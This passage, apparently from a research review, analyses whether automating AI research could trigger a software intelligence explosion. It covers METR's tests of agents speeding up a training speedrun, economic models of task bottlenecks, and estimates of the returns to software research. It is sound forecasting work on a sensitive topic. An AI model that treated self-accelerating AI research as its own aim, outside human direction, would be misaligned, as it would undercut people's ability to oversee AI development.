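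Three months later METR ran a more direct test. It gave six AI models the code from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of speedup, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. It could then calculate each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the model make equal progress. In the example above, the horizon was 34 units.

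The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed the results again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved the code by about 1.5% and 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

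At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours, or about three days of human work. Cunningham and Shetty had estimated that a burst was worth about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. Some of the gap may come from the starting point, because record 78 already contained improvements made by agents, and the model predicts that agents find less when earlier agents have already made improvements. The estimate also depends heavily on the human comparison. The horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120 if 1% of speedup costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

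The runs also don't establish that agents hit a ceiling. The newer models' gains kept rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. If that pattern held, returns would diminish steeply but never stop. A curve that eventually levels off can look much the same over a few doublings, and $10,000 is too little to tell the two apart. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* adds that the newest models could change the results.

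The evidence on human work fits the model better. The model assumes constant proportional returns for people, and the labour needed for a 1% speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

The model's assumption that people pick high and low apples at the same rate deserves more suspicion. It implies that an agent can always take the same fraction of what is left, however long people have been at work. If people pick the easy apples first, agents should find much less to improve in code that people have already worked on. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune his own small training program, nanochat, for about two days. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and cut training time by 11%, far more than any agent managed on the speedrun. The two programs differ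 in too many ways for this comparison to show whether people pick the easy apples first. Starting the same agents at early and late points in the speedrun would be a fairer test, but when METR started some from a 2024 record, the models had already learned improvements that people had made since.

### When the apples make the agent taller

So far the agent's reach has been fixed. If the tree is AI research itself, the apples go into building the next agent, which may be taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that in each generation the agents clear everything within reach, and that the next generation's reach grows in proportion to all the apples picked so far, once these pass a minimum needed to build a useful agent at all. Progress sustains itself without further human work if

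(extra reach per apple) × (apples per unit of height at the agent's current reach) > 1

The product is the amount of reach the next generation gains for each unit this one gained. Suppose it is 1.5 below a height of four metres, where apples are plentiful, and 0.5 above. A new model reaches 2.8 metres, 0.8 more than the one before. The next two generations gain 1.2 and 1.8 metres, growing as they would at the start of an explosion. The second of them reaches 5.8 metres, in the sparse part of the tree, so the following gains shrink to 0.9 and 0.45 metres, and reach never exceeds 7.6 metres.

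The condition as written applies to branches that people haven't picked from. If people have already taken half the apples at that height, a taller agent finds only the other half, so the branches must originally have been twice as dense with apples to have the same effect.

Cunningham and Shetty also restate the condition in terms of the time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon must improve the agents' research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. They offer the dynamic model only as a proof of concept. The result depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of current agents, which nobody has measured.

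### Growth spurts

Progress can also stall because AI speeds up only part of what has to get done, as in the growth spurts described earlier. Cunningham and colleagues relate overall efficiency, A, to the efficiencies of two necessary processes whose costs add, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps to improve only the second of the two processes. If both start with equal costs, a tenfold improvement in the second makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it alone can never more than double overall efficiency.

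The feedback loop weakens well before that limit. A 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 1% times that process's share of the total cost, and the share shrinks as the process improves. The last column of the table shows the percentage by which a 1% rise in overall efficiency must increase research output on the second process for overall progress to keep accelerating. The values come from the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, with β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, set to 1.

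| Improvement in second process | Overall efficiency | Its share of total cost | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 50% | 3 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 9% | 21 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 1% | 201 |

The figure needed would be 1 if the second process were the whole algorithm, but with two processes it starts at 3 and soon becomes impossible to reach. Acceleration can therefore be real but brief, unless AI begins to improve the other process too.

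The second cause is a low ceiling on improvement. The routine already running at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in efficiency, though some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to. The two causes can combine. If that routine uses half the total resources, doubling its efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75, so AI can raise overall efficiency by at most a factor of 1.33 by improving it.

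Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures. The speedrun's results are easy to check, since a training run takes under two minutes, so it may overstate what agents can do. In *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, Buntz (2026) reports on a preprint in which agents failed at open-ended research, where results are harder to check.

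### What experiments with today's agents can settle

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, Epoch AI) argues that existing data can't show whether automated research would lead to an explosion. Estimates of r often count published papers in one field as the research input, which misses ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. Researchers then apply an equation designed for economies growing a few percent a year to research inputs that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years.

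Ho and Whitfill therefore want controlled experiments. One would measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Experiments in the next year or two would use agents that can't yet do all of AI research. One objection is that such agents should show fading returns even if fully capable ones would not, and this is correct within the apple-picking model. The table shows, in the units of the earlier example, how much people would have to spend to match everything agents could ever find alone.

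| Share of apples within reach | Human spending needed to match the agents |
|---|---|
| 30% | 36 units |
| 90% | 230 units |
| 99% | 461 units |
| 100% | No limit |

An agent's progress has a ceiling unless the agent can find every improvement, including the hardest. Finding that today's agents level off is therefore not evidence that fully automated research would.

But in this model, the evidence from experiments would improve gradually as agents became able to reach more of the apples. Cunningham and Shetty link the model to Jones's equation, and if β = 1 in that equation, the elasticity of AI efficiency to cumulative spending is always 1 for people. For an agent that can reach 30% of the apples, the elasticity has fallen to 0.65 by the time the agent has picked 19% of all the apples on the tree. For one that can reach 99%, it is still 0.94 after the agent has picked 89%. An agent that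 can reach nearly all the apples would therefore behave for a long time much like one that can reach them all. Repeating the same test on each new AI model would also show how fast the share that agents can reach is rising, which a single test cannot.

The objection also doesn't apply to most of the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose, because people would do the research in them. If people with small compute budgets discover almost nothing, this suggests that compute limits research whether people or AI systems do it, though AI researchers might use compute more sparingly. The objection matters more for a cheaper version that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, in which AI labour replaces human labour in the randomised experiments. Poor results could then come from a lack of compute or from the agents' inability to find harder improvements, and it would be hard to tell which.

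The two sides would therefore accept different evidence. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data. Evidence that researchers keep finding improvements with little compute, or that small-scale results carry over to large models, would weaken the case that compute is a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill concede that experiments won't settle everything, because the models used to interpret them may be wrong and a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading company's training run.

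Someone who presses the objection would wait for agents that people can't overtake at any budget. METR notes that the expenditure horizon would then be undefined, and that researchers could measure returns to spending on agents directly, as they now do for people. If those returns faded, that would count against an explosion. But this evidence may arrive only after the acceleration has begun. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that even with it, forecasters would also need to know how quickly technology improves the ability to use more research effort at once.

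## Research tasks that only humans can do

An AI research project involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing and debugging code, and interpreting the results, and it usually fails if any of these tasks goes undone. Economists call such tasks complements. If AI does some of them almost for free and people have to do the rest, the human tasks limit how fast the research goes.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, because their products become cheap while people still need everything else. Growth then depends on the work that is essential but hard to improve. The paper applies this to research by modeling research output as an average over all tasks. If the elasticity of substitution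 (σ) between tasks is below 1, the average gives most weight to the tasks with the least output, called weak links.

### A ceiling on research output

Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over all the tasks of AI research, and call their output on each task 1. With σ = 0.5, total research output is the harmonic mean of the outputs on the separate tasks, which is also 1. AI then takes over half of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of each. The researchers move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each of those tasks and raises its output to 2. With half the outputs at 2 and the other half infinite, the harmonic mean is 4. A factor of 2 comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, and another factor of 2 comes from the automated tasks no longer holding down the average.

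For any automated share and any σ below 1, the most that research can produce with unlimited AI labour is

ceiling = human-only output × (1 − automated share)^(−1/(1−σ))

| σ between tasks | 20% automated | 50% automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 3.7 | 59 | 760,000 |

When σ = 0, extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, so AI helps only by freeing people to concentrate on the remaining tasks.

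The formula can produce something close to a threshold even if AI takes over tasks at a steady rate. If AI labour is abundant and the automated share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, then at σ = 0.61 the ceiling is 1.3 times the human-only level after one year, 5.9 times after five, 62 times after eight and 370 times after nine. The tasks automated in the ninth year are no more important than the others, but automating them halves the human-only share, from 20% to 10%. The first five years also halved that share, from 100% to 50%, so the ninth year alone multiplies the ceiling by as much as those five years did together.

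In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out similar limits for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. (He and Charles Jones, of Jones's equation, are the two Joneses in the earlier work.) He sets σ at 0.5 and assumes that a third of the budget goes to machines at the start. If those machines became infinitely productive but people kept all their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over 25% of people's tasks and did them infinitely well, progress would be 4 times as fast, and at 90% it would be 225 times as fast. These figures are 2.25 times what the formula gives, because the existing machines also improve.

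In the same example, progress cannot become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of people's tasks. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive the machines need to be. They have to become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, but only about 10 times if it takes over 80%.

The evidence for σ = 0.5 comes from earlier work by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. However, they compared people working with different colleagues, not people working with machines. Jones also notes that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate. This example is good evidence that speeding up one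 task achieves little, but it doesn't show what would happen if machines did most tasks.

### When the automated share keeps rising

Automating a fixed share of research tasks can raise research productivity only up to a fixed limit. Aghion and colleagues found that a one-time increase in automation therefore makes research more productive but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, as long as ideas get harder to find.

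Technology can improve exponentially without more researchers if AI keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If that fraction is 10% a year, the human-only share falls to 90%, 81% and 73% over the first three years. With the same number of researchers, the ceiling then rises by 31% a year at σ = 0.61, and by 11% even at σ = 0. In Jones's equation, this has the same effect as a workforce that grows at those rates.

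But the growth is steady, because automation follows a timetable set outside the model and doesn't speed up when technology does. In Aghion and colleagues' analysis, explosive growth with σ below 1 requires AI to do every task. If σ is 1, automating a large enough share of tasks is enough. If σ is above 1, people are no longer essential, and growth can explode without further automation.

In Tadepalli's model, AI progress, rather than a preset timetable, determines how fast the share of research tasks that are automated rises. Full automation turns out to be unnecessary.

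### Capability and efficiency

The model has separate variables for capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of tasks that are automated, and efficiency is how much AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so an AI system that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, not more capable.

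Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

automated share = 1 − A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. The constant c only sets the scale. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of inference compute, Z, are fixed. Multiplying efficiency by Z gives X, the AI labour measured as the equivalent number of human researchers. The company divides its people and compute among the tasks to produce as much research as possible, and the result enters Jones's equation as research input.

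The table gives research output as a multiple of the human-only level, calculated from Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61.

| AI labour compared with human researchers | 20% automated | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 1.8 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
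| Unlimited | 1.8 | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, raising AI labour from 10 times the human workforce to 1,000 times increases output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. If AI labour stays at 10 times the human workforce, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the amount of AI labour limits output. Total output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which is 11 in this case.

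An AI system may be able to do more tasks than it is worth giving it. Aghion and colleagues describe the same effect for machines in general: automating more tasks concentrates people on fewer tasks but spreads machines across more of them. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 50. If AI alone did half of the tasks, those tasks would get half as much labour as the tasks people do. The company would do better to give AI only a third of the tasks, or to have people help with AI's half.

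The apple-picking model in the previous section assumed that agents were cheap and plentiful, so only their reach held them back. Tadepalli's model has a limit on numbers as well, and each limit leads to a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Research output can exceed neither of these amounts:

total labour = L + X

human bottleneck = L × A^(μ/(1−σ))

The human bottleneck is the ceiling from before, with A^(−μ) in place of the human-only share. Once AI labour is much larger than the human workforce, total labour grows in proportion to A^η. In the long run, research output follows whichever limit grows more slowly. Jones's equation raises research output to the power λ and divides it by A^β to get the growth rate of A, so the growth rate keeps rising only if λη is greater than β and λμ/(1−σ) is greater than β too. Tadepalli writes these conditions as two returns:

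efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the returns to software research, r, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the human bottleneck doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour grows without limit, but the tasks that only people can do take up more and more of the real cost of research, and progress slows to the rate those tasks allow. If only the capability condition holds, a nearly fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add researchers when the number of computers is fixed. A large return of one kind can't make up for a shortfall in the other, because the smaller return determines the long-run acceleration.

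An explosion doesn't require full automation. The human-only share of research tasks, A^(−μ), stays above zero at any finite level of technology, but it only has to shrink fast enough for the people who remain to keep up. Aghion and colleagues ruled out an explosion in a case where the share doesn't keep shrinking in response to progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds, using a model of several research sectors, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

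These conditions concern the long run, and a system that fails one of them can still speed up a great deal first. Suppose capability returns are 3.45, Tadepalli's central estimate, but efficiency returns are only 0.9, with λ and β equal to 1. At the start, AI can do a quarter of the tasks and supplies ten times as much labour as people. In the model, the growth rate of A rises to four times its starting value by the time AI can do about 95% of tasks. It then starts to fall because AI labour becomes scarcer than human labour, but so slowly that AI would become about two million times as efficient before growth returned to its original pace. Tadepalli's definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes this case because the acceleration doesn't last, though physical limits might well end progress before the slowdown became noticeable.

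### Estimating the two returns

Because A has no natural unit, nobody can measure μ, η and β separately. Tadepalli gets round this with growth rates from a period in which research input grew steadily. For A to grow at a constant rate, β times its growth rate has to equal λ times the growth rate of research input. Substituting this into the two returns cancels everything that can't be measured:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input

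capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and research staff at leading AI companies at 0.86. Both rates are continuously compounded, so 0.92 means a rise of about 2.5 times a year. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

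Estimating capability is harder because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. He ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none of the longer ones. The automated share is the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. For example, if 70% of hours go into tasks that take less than a day, a system with a one-day horizon has an automated share of 70%.

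Estimating how much more work a longer time horizon would automate requires knowing how working hours divide between short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that, beyond four hours, working hours follow a Pareto distribution across task lengths, in which each doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of the remaining hours. He fits the distribution to 96 tasks from METR's time-horizon tests that skilled people completed while timed, and gets an exponent, called the tail index, of 1.31. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.40, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still had to do 30% of the work, one doubling would reduce this to 12%, and another to about 5%.

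By METR's figures, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Some of that growth came from more training compute, which is fixed in this scenario, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% that he attributes to software. The human-only share therefore shrinks at about 1.16 a year (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93). Dividing that rate by 0.39 × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45, so a doubling of cumulative research input raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research output about 11-fold, when a factor of 2 would be enough. Actual research output would rise by much less, because AI labour would become the tighter limit.

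Both conditions hold at these central values, but all six inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws of the six inputs, each from a range of plausible values, and calculated both returns for every draw. For each input, the last column of the table gives the share of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned only that input's value.

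| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, a year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research input, a year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizon, a year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

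The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both were above 1 in 49% of draws. Efficiency returns alone fell below 1 in 37%, capability returns alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. The median for capability returns was 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and the tail index extend much further down than up.

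Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, so different ranges would give a different figure. He argues that even if the model were exactly right, the data are too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development rather than what is happening now. They also come from different periods. Staff growth is measured largely since late 2022, but the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

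He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80% of draws. The growth of research input doesn't affect this comparison because it appears in both returns and cancels out.

### Why efficiency matters most

Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The remaining 31% comes from how efficiency combines with the other inputs, so removing it would require knowing both. The two conditions held together in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

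Efficiency is also what the sources disagree about most. Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each estimate by his growth rate for research input shows what that estimate would imply by itself.

| Source of the estimate | Growth of efficiency, a year | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
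| Falling compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Falling compute needed for image recognition | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The first estimate is closest to the quantity used in the model, since it covers the compute needed to run AI rather than to train it. But it is based on a small set of open-weight models, and it infers their compute use from prices, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

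The third estimate comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without specific innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of training scale. If that factor were the right measure, the efficiency condition would fail by a wide margin. This almost never happens in the simulation, because the combined range starts at 0.42, more than four times the third estimate. The 49% figure therefore doesn't fully reflect how much the sources disagree.

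The figure for σ in the sensitivity analysis is low because σ affects only the capability condition, which usually holds by a wide margin, so learning its value seldom changes whether both conditions hold. Bottlenecks between tasks still matter, because σ has a much larger effect on how far research speeds up along the way. With half of the tasks automated, the ceiling is 2 times the human-only level at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for σ and 59 times at the top. No one has directly estimated σ between AI and human research labour, and Tadepalli's central value comes from a model of the whole economy.

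### How well the assumptions hold up

Tadepalli's ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs, but not about the equations themselves. The most consequential assumption is that elasticities are constant, which means that a 1% rise in technology always shrinks the human-only share of tasks by the same percentage, however few are left. The last tasks may be far harder to automate than the earlier ones. If AI could never do 5% of research tasks, research output could never exceed about 2,200 times the human-only level at σ = 0.61, or 20 times at σ = 0. Acceleration would eventually stop, though at σ = 0.61 only after an enormous increase in output. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how strongly they might limit progress.

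The ceiling also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. When 99% of tasks are automated, a company's entire research staff would be working on the other 1%, and the ceiling holds only if putting 100 times as many people on each task produces 100 times as much. Jones's λ doesn't account for crowding within tasks, because it applies to research output as a whole. If extra people on a task add nothing, the exponent in the ceiling falls from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). Capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 2.1 at the central values, and below 1 if σ is less than about 0.43. Since 0.43 is close to the middle of Tadepalli's range for σ, crowding could matter a good deal.

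Very little data supports the assumption that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution. If they did, the tail index would be about the same wherever the tail begins. In METR's tasks, Tadepalli finds an index of 0.52 when he fits all tasks longer than one hour, 0.73 above two hours and 1.31 above four. Only 15 tasks are longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. With an index of 0.52, doubling the horizon would automate 30% of the remaining work, compared with 60% for an index of 1.31.

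Part of the rise in the index may come from how METR built its tests. Real research projects often take weeks, but the tests contain no measured tasks that long, and leaving out the longest tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is. The highest value in Tadepalli's range, 1.87, has the same problem because it comes from a study that asked software developers for tasks of at most two hours. The true index for AI research could therefore be well below 1.31. But with an index of 0.52 and the other inputs at their central values, capability returns would still be about 1.4. They fall below 1 only if a doubling of the horizon automates less than about 23% of the remaining work, or if σ is also low.

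Tasks can also be difficult for reasons other than length. METR rates its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and none has more than eight of them. The tasks have a clear scope, need little background knowledge and can be scored automatically. Deciding which of two research directions to pursue may take an experienced person an hour, but it has none of these properties. In Tadepalli's model, AI would have been able to make that decision as soon as its time horizon passed one hour. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, in some cases within hours.

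Reliability is also a concern, because a 50% time horizon means that the system fails half the time on tasks of that length. A company could hardly hand those tasks over without checking the results. Tadepalli replies that METR found the same doubling time for horizons at 50% and 80% success, and that only the growth rate enters his calculation. This is a reasonable defence of the estimated returns, but the automated share at any given date would still be lower if research needs greater reliability.

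Anthropic's totals allow a rough check that doesn't depend on task lengths. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own in March 2026, and 26% in August. The share that AI did not do largely on its own therefore fell by about a quarter in five months. Tadepalli's formula gives a fall of about 65% over the same period at the horizon's growth rate since 2023. Using the rate of decline from Anthropic's figures instead, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the calculated capability returns from 3.45 to just below 1.

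That comparison is limited evidence. It covers one company over a short period, and Anthropic measured the work AI did, not all the work it could have done. Companies may take months to trust a new model with work it can already do, and automation that starts from almost nothing may speed up later. But the comparison suggests that the capability condition is less likely to hold than the 85% of draws in which it held would imply.

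Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so AI labour can replace human labour without any more experiments. His upper estimate of research input partly allows for this by counting experiment compute as well as staff. On that estimate, research input grew at 1.15 a year, which lowers efficiency returns to 0.80. A full treatment would also have to consider how easily researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

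Another omission has the opposite effect. The model treats an AI system that became much better than any person at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that one task, so it can't represent an acceleration driven mainly by superhuman research judgement. It also excludes full automation, because people keep some of the tasks at every level of technology. Once AI does all of them, the human bottleneck disappears, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the returns to software research.

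## Returns to software research after full automation

Some models skip the gradual automation of research tasks and start when AI can do all of them. These models require a value for r, but any estimate has to come from past research, which people did using more compute every year.

### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r, which Tadepalli used for efficiency returns, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For example, if a field's research staff doubles every year while its software efficiency triples, efficiency doubles 1.58 times for each doubling of staff, so r is 1.58. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when growth isn't steady. A team that never grew but kept improving its software would have an infinite r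 by this method, even if it was quickly running out of ideas.

Better methods fit Jones's equation to a series of measurements. The equation has three unknown parameters, so fitting it requires measurements of efficiency on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy. But for most fields of AI, the only available figure is an average growth rate over several years.

Research input is hard to measure because it is unclear whose work to count. For chess programs, it could be the people who work on the best ones or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study, but they couldn't construct a research series that covered all the technologies that contributed to it, such as generators, fluorescent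 bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research input makes the equation fit significantly better than assuming that research has no effect. Research clearly does have an effect, so this result mainly shows how little anyone can learn about r from such data.

Efficiency is also hard to measure, because researchers have to infer it. They can track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on one benchmark, or they can fit a statistical model to many systems and average over them. Both methods give a single number for something that varies. The same innovation may save more compute in a large model than in a small one, or help on a narrow benchmark and do little on a broad one.

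### Competing rates of algorithmic progress

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency. The last row of the table is a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| What doubled in efficiency | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training for image recognition (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Running image recognition (OpenAI) | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
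| Training for image recognition (Epoch AI) | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
| Training for translation | Shorter | 4–6 months |
| Training to play Go | Shorter | 4 months |
| Training to play the video game Dota | Shorter | 25 days |
| Training language models | 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Cost of running language models of equal performance | From late 2021 | 3.6 months |
| All AI software together | Recent | 3.6 months (10-fold a year) |

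The 3.6 months for running costs partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. The 8 months for training leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and programs around the model. Eth and Davidson choose a value in between, about six months, for both training and running. They also looked at algorithms outside AI. On problems with very large datasets, nearly half of algorithm families had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

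These differences are large enough to change whether the estimated r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If research labour grew at the same rate, a doubling time of eight months gives an r between 0.9 and 1.5, while tenfold progress a year gives an r between 2.1 and 3.3. The eight-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which widens the first range to between 0.5 and 2.4.

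Some of the measured progress may also depend on model size. In the retraining study described earlier, only an efficiency gain of about 2.6-fold was independent of training scale, which would put r near 0.1. That estimate is probably too low for a company that automates its research with a large cluster, because innovations that help more at larger scales are worth more than 2.6-fold there, even if the cluster never grows.

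A company with fixed hardware might not be able to keep finding algorithmic improvements. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Eth and Davidson worry that fixed hardware would leave researchers no new scales to explore. In the past, each increase in hardware let them look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy ones.

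### From chess programs to language models

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests as the research input and converted the gains in strength into equivalent savings in computing time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work, gives an r of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. An r above 1 would mean acceleration, and the estimate doesn't rule that out because 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. Every test takes both a programmer's idea and computer time, so the 0.83 describes returns when both grow together.

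For other kinds of software, the same researchers had only one growth rate for efficiency and a count of authors who published on the subject. They started with deliberately vague prior beliefs about the parameters and updated them on that one data point, so the priors still affect the results.

| Field | Research input | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
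| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 |

For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because its data are better, though a chess program is less like a language model than an image classifier is. Epoch AI also notes that r = 1 is the threshold for acceleration only if efficiency means the compute needed to run AI. The computer vision estimate is instead based on training efficiency, and the estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is based on how much data training takes.

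Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, adding language models and using published papers as the research input. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all lie between 1 and 3, and are highest for language models. The uncertainty is again wide enough to include values above and below 1.

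They then repeated the calculation with OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 0.85 a year, compute at 1.3 and efficiency at 1.1. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, makes research input grow at 1.15 a year and puts r at 0.96. Changing the measure of input was enough to move the estimate for language models across the threshold. Neither measure is clearly better, because the company's figures leave out academic research that it also draws on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r. The next section covers Ho and Whitfill's calculation of how much lower r would be if compute for experiments stopped growing.

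Chan and colleagues identify a bias in nearly all of these figures. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and some of the software progress may have come from the additional experiments it allowed. Dividing all the progress by the growth in researchers attributes those gains to the researchers and makes r too high.

Eth and Davidson start from the same evidence and make two rough adjustments. Better training algorithms, improvements made after training and faster ways of running a model multiply one another's effects, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly don't measure, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess is therefore that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. The lower range, which includes 1, is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion.

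An r of 4 would not be unusual for technology. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though they suspect both are too high. Bloom and his colleagues found an r of 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25.

### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

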